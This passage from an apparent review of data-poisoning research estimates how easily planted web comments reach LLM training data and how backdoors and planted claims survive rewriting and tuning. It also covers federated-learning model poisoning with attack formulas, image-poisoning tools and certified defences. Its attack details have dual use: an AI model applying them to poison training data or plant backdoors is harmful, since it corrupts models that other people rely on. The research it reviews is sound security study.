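| Not filtered | pages that pass general rules (28.8%), then language checks (40.4%), then a quality score (47.1%) | 5.5% |

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

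The 190,000 pages are picked at random from the crawl, and almost all of them have no comments. If the attacker skips those, the first factor no longer applies, and the same estimate implies only about 6,300 planted comments. The 190,000 figure therefore makes the attack look harder than it is, provided that the other two factors are right.

Most of the loss happens in the filters, and the poison seems to have little to do with it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages, which passed 5.5% of the time. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the article above it. This would also explain why Graf and colleagues saw no significant gain from having a language model reword the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

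The comparison they stress, between 0.13% of Common Crawl and Wikipedia's smaller 0.067% share of Dolma 3, is weaker than it looks. An attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the crawl that allows it, and would then have written a few dozen words on each page rather than the whole document. The comparison also uses a share of crawled pages for the attacker but a share of a finished dataset for Wikipedia, and filters have already removed most of the crawl from that dataset.

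HALFLIFE all but ruled out advertisements as another way to get poison into the training data, even though advertising networks place outsiders' text on a huge number of pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl. Most slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When they visited 10,000 pages with software that does run the code, most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic links or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written.

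### What rewriting removes

The 0.13% figure does not account for rewriting, in which a developer uses a language model to turn messy web text into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting separately on pages that had passed the filters. They planted the four kinds of poison Zhang and colleagues had used, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | What had to survive | Documents where it survived |
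|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | the trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | the repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but a backdoor is useless to the attacker if the rewriting model has deleted its trigger. Paraphrasing destroys the repetition poison almost completely, though the poison may still get past most filters, as Zhang and colleagues expected, because it is ordinary English. Plain claims survive much better, since a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep what a text asserts. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the inclusion probability for such claims would fall from 0.13% to a little under 0.09%.

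### How far to trust the estimate

The largest gap in the estimate is that it leaves out moderation. Graf and colleagues replaced only comments that sites had already accepted and left up, so the planted text never had to pass moderation itself. They acknowledge that sites may have bot protections that do not show in the saved page. If spam filters and moderators removed nine in ten planted comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts, or about 1.9 million random pages.

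Many sites also require an account to comment. An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they were otherwise typical, the inclusion probability would be about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 pages. The appendix is hard to reconcile with the main text, which used twice as many archive files but found comments on only 3.4% of 181,857 pages, or about 6,200. The two counts must differ in sample or method, so the 3.4% is uncertain.

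The other two factors apply to one set of tools. Stricter filters would admit less poison and looser ones more, and outsiders seldom know which a company uses. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, which would bring the probability close to zero without the company having to recognise any poison.

The figure of 250 documents also doesn't apply well to comments. It comes from a gibberish backdoor, the kind of poison that rewriting removes, and those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. For planted claims, the smallest amount Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million random pages to get that many into the training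 data. A smaller amount might work, but nobody has shown that 250 comments would be enough.

### Does the effect outlast later training?

Poison that reaches the training set must still keep its effect through post-training. Graf and colleagues tested planted claims about three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They trained models of five sizes on poisoned text, then on clean example conversations (instruction tuning). At each stage they measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, for the lowest and highest poisoning rates.

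| Parameters | 0.001% poison: before → after tuning | Share kept | 0.1% poison: before → after tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 60% | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 66% | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 65% | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 14% | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 21% | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

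At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models kept a slightly higher percentage at lower rates, but only because the effect had been smaller before tuning. After tuning, the effect in these models was almost the same even with a hundred times as much poison. The test used three pairs of rivals, with 20 questions for each, so the effect that remained in the larger models could be due to chance.

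Those results are for poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tested the text without speaker labels, which made it look more like an ordinary comment and more likely to go unnoticed. With this version, the largest model showed no effect after tuning (−0.3 points).

Zhang and colleagues had more success with larger models and other kinds of poison. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then on clean conversations and pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this further training. The strongest was a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, with no visible effect on other prompts. It still worked when only 0.001% of the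 tokens were poisoned. A second backdoor made the models repeat their instructions, which could expose a company's private prompts. The third attack planted claims that shifted the models' preferences.

The fourth attack, meant to make the models answer harmful requests, failed. With the trigger present, the models often produced nonsense but were no less safe than clean ones. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of poison, which an outsider usually can't do. Zhang and colleagues caution that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly, since the models were trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full dataset.

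Zhang and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data and did not test any filters. Together with the rewriting experiment, their results suggest a trade-off for the attacker. The gibberish backdoor lasts best through later training, but rewriting removes it from almost every document. Plain claims usually survive rewriting, but in the larger of Graf's models they had little or no effect after instruction tuning. Nobody has yet followed one kind of poison from a public web page to a finished assistant.

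The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in AI agents during pretraining could survive clean post-training, and they were stronger in the larger models.

### Published poison cannot adapt

The poisoner is also at a disadvantage because they have to commit to an attack first, while the trainer can wait for better methods. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how this affects two portrait-altering tools, Fawkes and LowKey. Both tools worked against an ordinary model that one of them had been built to fool. The model misidentified people who had altered all their online pictures 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

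Anyone can use the tools, however, including the companies they are meant to defeat. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photographs of other people through them and trained a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. The model then recognised users of the tools as well as anyone else. A separate detector found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so it raised very few false alarms and missed very few altered pictures.

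A company that knew nothing about the tools could defeat them by waiting for newer models. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a face-recognition model built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month. Updating a tool did not restore the protection if older pictures remained. When the second version of Fawkes had altered all of a person's pictures, one model failed to recognise them every time, but it failed only 6% of the time when half of the pictures still had the first version's alterations. A single unaltered picture online could also undo much of the protection, and most people had posted pictures before any of these tools existed.

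Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because a new defence works on old pictures but a new attack does not. They experimented on curated collections of celebrity photographs, with each of 20 people in turn as the poisoner, so the exact error rates may not carry over to a real face search engine, but the argument against an arms race does not depend on those rates.

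Nightshade is a tool that lets artists poison models that generate pictures from text (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). It alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model's internal features for it resemble those of a cat. The picture still looks like a dog and has a correct caption, but a model trained on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. About 100 altered pictures were usually enough to poison one concept. With 200, the attack succeeded at least 72% of the time, even when the attacker had prepared the pictures on a different model from the victim's.

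The number is small because few training pictures show any one thing. Even "dog" appears in the captions of only about 0.1% of images in a typical collection. Shan and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned pictures needed grows with the number of clean pictures of related things, and is about 2% of it. They trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 each. At those rates, a collection of 600 million would contain 600,000 pictures of dogs, and an attacker would need 12,000 poisoned ones. The figure of 100 therefore applies mainly to small training sets and to updates of existing models, where the old clean pictures no longer counteract the poison.

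Shan and colleagues expected trainers to collect little of the poison, so they wanted each poisoned picture to be strong enough to make up for this. The poison also cannot affect pictures that a company has already collected, as one of the researchers confirmed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023). To test how long the damage lasts, the researchers trained a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean images, and the attack still worked 84% of the time. This is a mild test, because only about 200 of those images would be of dogs, fewer than the 500 poisoned images the model had learned from.

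Existing defences hardly affected Nightshade in 2023. Removing pictures with an unusually high training loss, removing those that seemed not to match their captions and writing new captions each lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public Nightshade tool to produce examples and trained a system to recognise its alterations. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, flagged no clean ones and could remove the poison. By then, people had downloaded Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

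Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would still achieve its aim if a company detected and threw out every poisoned picture, because the artist's work would stay out of the training set. This no longer holds if the company can clean the pictures and use them. Cleaning a web-scale collection would take some effort, but the company only has to search for alterations it already knows how to find.

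A trainer may not need a special tool to remove protection from pictures. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, prompted ordinary image-editing models to remove noise from protected pictures. This defeated six other kinds of protection and worked better than methods designed to remove them. More capable models did this better, so protection that works today will probably get weaker. They also tried to design alterations that would resist this method, but failed in both of the systems they tried. They did not test Nightshade, but it also relies on small changes to a picture.

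The advantage of moving last has limits. A better filter can't fix a model that has already learned from the poison, so the company would have to retrain it or go back to an older version. The evidence also comes from altered images, which exploit how particular networks process pictures, so a new network may not react to them. A false claim in plain English doesn't depend on how a particular network works. A newer model will understand it at least as well as an old one did, and the claim contains no added noise for a cleaning tool to remove.

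## How strong is poisoning by participants in federated learning?

In federated learning, outsiders do some of the training themselves, whereas someone who plants poison on the web takes no part in training. A company that wants to learn from private data, such as what people type on their phones, leaves the data on each phone and has the phone train the model a little. Google uses this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

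Training goes in rounds. The server picks $n$ of the $N$ participants, called clients, and sends them the current weights $\theta^t$ of the shared model, known as the global model. Client $k$ trains on its own data, arrives at weights $\theta_k^t$ and returns only the difference, its update $\nabla_k^t$. In the simplest scheme, the server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_k^t, \qquad \nabla_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$$

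where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check them for poison.

### Poisoning the data or forging the update

An attacker can poison the data on a device and let the ordinary software compute the update, without breaking into that software. However, the attacker learns very little this way. The model that a phone uses for its predictions is separate from the one in training, so querying it gives no information about the current global model.

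In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software on their devices and sends the server any numbers they like. They can also read the global model's weights in each round that the server selects one of those devices.

A forged update can do far more damage than poisoned data. Suppose 49 honest clients each send an update that raises a certain weight by 0.1, and a fiftieth client sends −104.9. The average is −2, so the one forged update outweighs the other 49. Poisoned data cannot produce every update that a client could forge. For example, if part of a network outputs the larger of two values, the gradient of that output with respect to either value is 0 or 1, whatever the data.

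### Which attackers are plausible?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked which of these attackers a real service would face. They studied only availability attacks, and sorted attackers by whether they poison data or forge updates, whether they can see the global model, and whether they act once before training or adapt in every round. They consider two of the eight resulting combinations realistic.

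One attacker poisons data once, without seeing the model. The other forges updates in every round and sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised device. Of the remaining six combinations, two are ruled out because an attacker who can forge updates can also see the model. In three more, the attacker can see the model but only poisons data or acts only once, although someone with that much access could do more damage. In the last, the attacker adapts the data in every round without seeing the model, and so has nothing to adapt to.

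Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could plausibly control at most 0.1% of clients to poison data and 0.01% to forge updates. Earlier papers on availability attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would mean 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of $25 for a cheap device. The attacker would also have to evade malware checks and keep up with changes to the app. An insider who could reach a tenth of all devices through the app could probably control the server too.

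These limits are informed judgements about large, well-protected services. They come from surveys and discussions among specialists rather than counts of compromised devices, and two of the four researchers worked at Google.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). To poison data, the attacker changed the labels and added noisy copies until each compromised client had 20,000 to 50,000 examples. An honest client had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. To forge an update, the attacker trained the model to do worse and then scaled the resulting update to get past the server's defence.

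These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Shejwalkar and colleagues give in their introduction for a server that simply averages.

| Dataset | Clients (selected per round) | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

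They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because most rounds include no compromised client. The table supports this for poisoned data, but the conclusion is generous for forged updates, since the same paper calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. The numbers are also uncertain. The results section puts the FEMNIST losses at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for forged updates, which reverses the order in the table. The CIFAR-10 test can only approximate the threat of 0.01% compromised clients, because 0.01% of its 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

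The way they measured accuracy matters even more, because the paper compares the highest accuracy each model reached at any point in training. The losses can therefore look moderate even if the model is later ruined. Against plain averaging, the forged update can be $10^{20}$ times its normal size, and they report that one such update ruins the model. With 0.01% of FEMNIST clients compromised, the server would select at least one of them during the 500 rounds in about nine out of ten training runs. The reported losses apply to a server that notices the collapse and returns to its best saved copy, and a server that deployed the model from the last round could do much worse.

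The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three:

- Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$, replacing $\nabla$ with $\nabla \cdot \min(1, \tau/\|\nabla\|)$.
- Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.
- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours.

In the example with fifty clients, a threshold of 0.1 would turn −104.9 into −0.1, and the average would be 0.096, almost what the honest clients' updates alone would have given. With any of the three defences, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point at plausible shares of compromised clients, and most reduced it by less than 1 point even when 1% of clients were compromised. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients forging updates, accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and trimmed mean but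 fell by up to 5 points with norm-bounding.

Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, while the computation Multi-Krum needs grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether production systems need the more elaborate defences. Limiting how much data each client contributes also helped. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging, poisoned data had a negligible effect when up to 1% of clients each held 1,000 times the normal amount of data.

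*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine federated-learning platforms from industry, only two of which offer aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. The list covers software toolkits, so it does not show what Google or Apple run. Some platforms also support secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server, which makes forged updates harder to spot.

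### Fake clients and small federations

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% assume that the attacker has to compromise real devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between papers to whether they make this assumption. In papers that assume less than 1% malicious clients, the target is a service such as Gboard or Siri, which tries to keep out fake devices. In papers that assume more than 10%, the attacker creates fake clients, for instance by running many simulated Android phones on one computer. This is cheap and could work against a smaller service built on third-party code.

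Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured what fake clients could do. They added 240 to a system with 1,200 genuine ones. Earlier attacks often pushed a weight up in one round and down in the next, so that their effects partly cancelled out. The new attack picks a random direction for every weight at the start and keeps to it. Each fake client sends

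$$g^t = k^t \odot s$$

where $s$ is a fixed list of +1s and −1s, $k^t$ sets the size of the push on each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attacker watches how the global model moves and reduces the pushes if the server seems to be filtering them out.

The attack required no knowledge of the genuine clients' data or of the defence. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, it raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse.

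The result doesn't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because a sixth of the clients were fake, which at Gboard's scale would require 200 million fake phones. They argue that a company that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. The advice is sensible, but it means their reassuring results apply only to companies that can already keep out fake accounts on that scale.

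Federations of a few large organisations, such as banks or hospitals, have at most about 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations whose customers supplied poisoned data, and found almost no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test an organisation that forges its own updates. They argue that this is unlikely because the members are bound by contracts, maintain their systems professionally and would risk prosecution. Those reasons may make an attack unlikely, but they don't limit its effect. One dishonest member out of 50 would be 2% of the clients, present in every round, and plain averaging would give it the same power as the fiftieth client in the example above.

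### Backdoors under production conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues left out backdoors and targeted attacks, and they acknowledge that earlier researchers had planted backdoors in federated systems using simple relabelled data, despite strong defences. A backdoor does not have to overcome the honest clients' training on ordinary inputs, so a low success rate for availability attacks is weak evidence of how well backdoors work.

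Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions than many earlier experiments, which had guaranteed the attacker a place in every round. The server chose clients at random, 1% to 10% of them were malicious, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. If the server chooses ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 70 clients to be 99% certain of having at least four among the ten.

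They also changed the measure of success. Results in federated learning fluctuate from round to round, so they averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and reported how much it varied:

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \text{ASR}_t$$

where $R$ is the set of final rounds and $\text{ASR}_t$ the success rate after round $t$.

In idealised conditions, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. In realistic conditions, the results depended on the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack that uses rare inputs still worked consistently, but three others mostly failed. On Purchase100, one attack reached a high success rate at only one poisoning level, where ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Adding more poison did not always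 make an attack more successful.

Backdoors therefore remain a danger at shares well below the old 20%, though these tests do not reach the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, because with 100 clients the smallest possible share is 1%. The paper also overstates the attacker's difficulty when it puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, since that figure applies to one particular client. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one of them is present in each of five rounds in a row is about 13%. The paper includes no results for availability attacks, so it does not directly retest the earlier findings.

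Other recent work still assumes a large share of malicious clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, and 40% used only simple attacks. In its own experiments, 20% of clients are malicious, to allow comparison with earlier studies, although Shejwalkar had argued against such high figures four years before.

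*XFED* (2026), which presents a new way to forge updates, also assumes that 20% of clients are attackers, in a system that selects 100 of 10,000 clients per round. It attributes some unexpected results to rounds with few attackers or none. At 20%, a round would contain 20 attackers on average, and the chance of it containing none is about one in five billion. At 0.01%, 99 rounds in 100 would contain none, and the experiment would need to imitate that condition.

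### Data that imitate a forged update

All this work treats poisoned data as much weaker than forged updates. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested whether poisoning is weaker because it acts only through data or because the poisoner usually knows so little, by giving a data poisoner the same information and opportunities to intervene as an attacker who forges gradients.

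At every training step, their attacker knows the model's current weights, the rule that updates them, the method of combining gradients and the way the system assembles its batches. The attacker does not see the clean examples in the current batch, but has a separate set of images from the same source, and can add newly made poison to every batch. The attack repeats four operations:

1. Compute gradients on the attacker's own images, to estimate what the clean batch will contribute.
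2. Work out a harmful gradient. In the most successful version, this is $g_{atk} = \bar{g} - z\sigma$, where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the estimated gradients, $\sigma$ their standard deviation for each weight, and $z$ a number chosen to do the most damage.
3. Search for images and labels whose own gradient comes as close as possible to $g_{atk}$, keeping every pixel within the range of a real image file.
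4. Add those images to the batch, wait for the model to update, and start again.

Step 3 may fail, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values and the network had 1.6 million weights, so most gradients have no matching image. Even so, training collapsed in three runs out of four with 1% poison in each batch, plain averaging and the ordinary optimiser. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first time that a minority of poisoned data has reduced a neural network to random guessing.

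The poisoned data were still weaker than the gradients they imitated. Forged gradients at the same 1% reduced the network to chance accuracy with either optimiser. With the Adam optimiser, poisoned images only slowed training. At 20% poison, the network took 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy of 61%, while a clean network took four to reach 67%. A small vision transformer trained with Adam did collapse, but only with more poison. Multi-Krum and stopping training early both gave partial protection. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones. The experiments were small, with four runs per setting, and the network was a poor classifier even without poison.

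The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. The data poisoner in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests prepares the data once and never sees the global model. If 0.1% of clients are compromised and the server selects 50 per round, 95% of rounds contain no poison. The attacker of Bouaziz and colleagues reads the weights before every step and poisons every batch. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed this as one of several unrealistic combinations, arguing that anyone with so much access would forge the update directly. Bouaziz and colleagues call their own threat model impractical for now. They also did not simulate phones that train for several steps before sending an update, so poisoning 1% of a batch in their tests is not equivalent to compromising 1% of clients.

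Researchers disagree about how much poison to expect. Bouaziz and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 15% of Twitter accounts are bots, and argue that developers should expect much more than a fraction of a per cent of poison. But those bots belong to many owners with different aims, and few are likely to be working together against one model.

Their result does remove one reason for confidence. If data can imitate a forged gradient, a company is not safe just because participants supply only data. Protection comes from hiding the current weights, selecting clients unpredictably and limiting what each one contributes. A service that verified its training software on every phone, but let the owner read the model and change the data between rounds, would stop forged updates but not this attack.

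## Are defences tested better than attacks?

A federated server can only check the updates it receives, but a developer who trains a model in one place can clean the data before training, change the training so that poison has less effect, or inspect the finished model. Each kind of defence relies on an assumption about how poison behaves, so it will do well in a test where every attack fits that assumption.

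### Cleaning data, changing training and inspecting models

One common way to clean data is to remove outliers. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) mentions a version that discards anything outside a certain radius in feature space. The defender takes these steps:

1. Run every training example $x$ through a network to get its feature vector $\phi(x)$.
2. Average the vectors of all examples with the same label $y$ to find the centre of the class, $\mu_y$.
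3. Remove every example for which $\|\phi(x) - \mu_y\| > r_y$, where $r_y$ is the chosen radius.
4. Train the model on what remains.

This filter works if the poison lies far from the clean examples with the same label, as a picture of a dog labelled "fish" probably would. An attacker who expects the filter can look for poison that stays inside the radius.

Other defences change the training. Some limit how far any one example can move the weights, much as norm-bounding limits a client's update. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, relies on the fact that networks tend to learn a trigger faster than they learn what the objects look like. The developer trains the network briefly and sets aside the few examples with the lowest loss, which are the ones the network learned fastest. The developer then continues training on the rest, and afterwards adjusts the weights to raise the loss on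 the examples set aside, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label. The method will miss poison that the network learns slowly.

The third option is to inspect a finished model, which may be the only one for somebody who has downloaded it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, describe such a test for models that summarise text. It looks for poisoning that changes the summaries in general, without a trigger. They observed that poisoned models depend too heavily on the opening sentences of a document. The defender makes small changes to those sentences that keep their meaning, then counts how often the summary leaves them out. If $E_{clean}$ is the rate of omission for the original documents and $E_{adv}$ the rate for the altered ones, the model's sensitivity is

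$$\text{SAP} = \frac{E_{adv} - E_{clean}}{E_{clean}}$$

Suppose a model omits the opening sentences of 10% of the original documents. Its score is 3 if it omits them in 40% of the altered ones, and 8.5 if it omits them in 95%. These scores match the averages that Thota and Nilizadeh measured for clean models and for models with 10% poisoned data. They treat a model as poisoned if it scores at least 7.5.

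### How a vote can guarantee a result

All three methods might fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by splitting up the training data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions, using only the content of that example.
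2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition.
3. All $k$ classifiers vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing an example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another label $c'$. The prediction cannot change if the attacker makes no more than

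$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds one vote for a rival that would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 34 of 50 classifiers vote "frog", 15 vote "ship" and one votes for something else. Each poisoned image can change at most one vote from "frog" to "ship", which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine poisoned images, "frog" still leads 25 to 24, but a tenth could make "ship" win. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned image controls the classifier trained on it. The proof also holds if the data already contain poison when the developer counts the votes, because the prediction would have been the same on any dataset that differs by no more than $\bar{\rho}$ examples.

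Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the defence could tolerate for at least half of the test images:

| Data and type of attack | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
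| CIFAR-10, any change | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Using more partitions raises the largest possible guarantee, which is about half the number of partitions, but leaves each classifier with less data. With 250 partitions, each CIFAR-10 classifier has about 200 images and is usually wrong, so the votes are spread over more classes and the winning class leads by less. The last two rows apply only if the attacker can change labels but not pictures, the reverse of a clean-label attack. Every classifier can then safely learn features from all the pictures and needs its own partition only for the labels.

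The general guarantee for CIFAR-10 is far too small to cover most published attacks. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee of nine changes covers only four altered images, whereas the attacks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' from-scratch benchmark alter 500. An attack that alters more than four images might still fail, but the proof does not guarantee this. The vote's accuracy is also 70%, well below the 95% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

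Better voting schemes may not raise these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. With 50,000 training images and $n = 1{,}000$, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned images. If the conjecture is right, partition voting with the most efficient learner already comes within a constant factor of the limit, and the way to tolerate more poison is to find learners that need less data.

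Sparse data make the problem worse. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with networks of linked items, only a few of which are labelled. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten partitions, and there was hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

The guarantee can be larger when the defender knows how many false labels it takes to change each classifier's vote. If each classifier needs at least three, an attacker needs three times as many to overturn the result as when one is assumed to be enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates these thresholds for very wide networks. With robust classifiers, a few partitions then gave better guarantees than many, but only against false labels.

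### Guarantees for generated text

Text is harder to certify because there are many possible outputs, and changing one token affects every later one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that the output will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not become one particular harmful output. The second is easier to give. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for word A, 40 for word B and none for a harmful word C. Eleven poisoned examples could be enough to make B win, but making C win would take at least 34, because C has to overtake both A and B.

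Ghitu and Wicker tested the second guarantee on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a small language model, 100 each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. That is more than the few dozen examples Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors during fine-tuning, although Ghitu and Wicker don't treat triggers as a separate threat. After fine-tuning, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40%.

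The system is slow in use because every answer needs all 500 models. On one graphics processor, the response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel would bring it back down, but would take far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees that free text will not change at all were much weaker. Plain voting among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers could guarantee that an average of about six tokens would stay unchanged if one example was poisoned, and no more than half a token if nine were.

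The same 20-model vote did much better against an actual attack, reducing its success rate from as much as 48.9% to less than 6% when 10% of the preference data was poisoned. No proof covers this result, since 20 models can guarantee an output against at most nine poisoned examples. The attack came from earlier work and was not designed to defeat voting, so one that was might do more damage.

### What 183 defence papers tested

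Most defences have no proof and depend on experiments like that last one. In a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined how researchers run such experiments for backdoors. The review covers 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, almost all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Nearly 60% of the defences act on a finished model, 33% act during training, and very few act on the data before training.

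More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that the 73% used only the two small datasets. This is probably a mistake, because they also found that most papers used three datasets.

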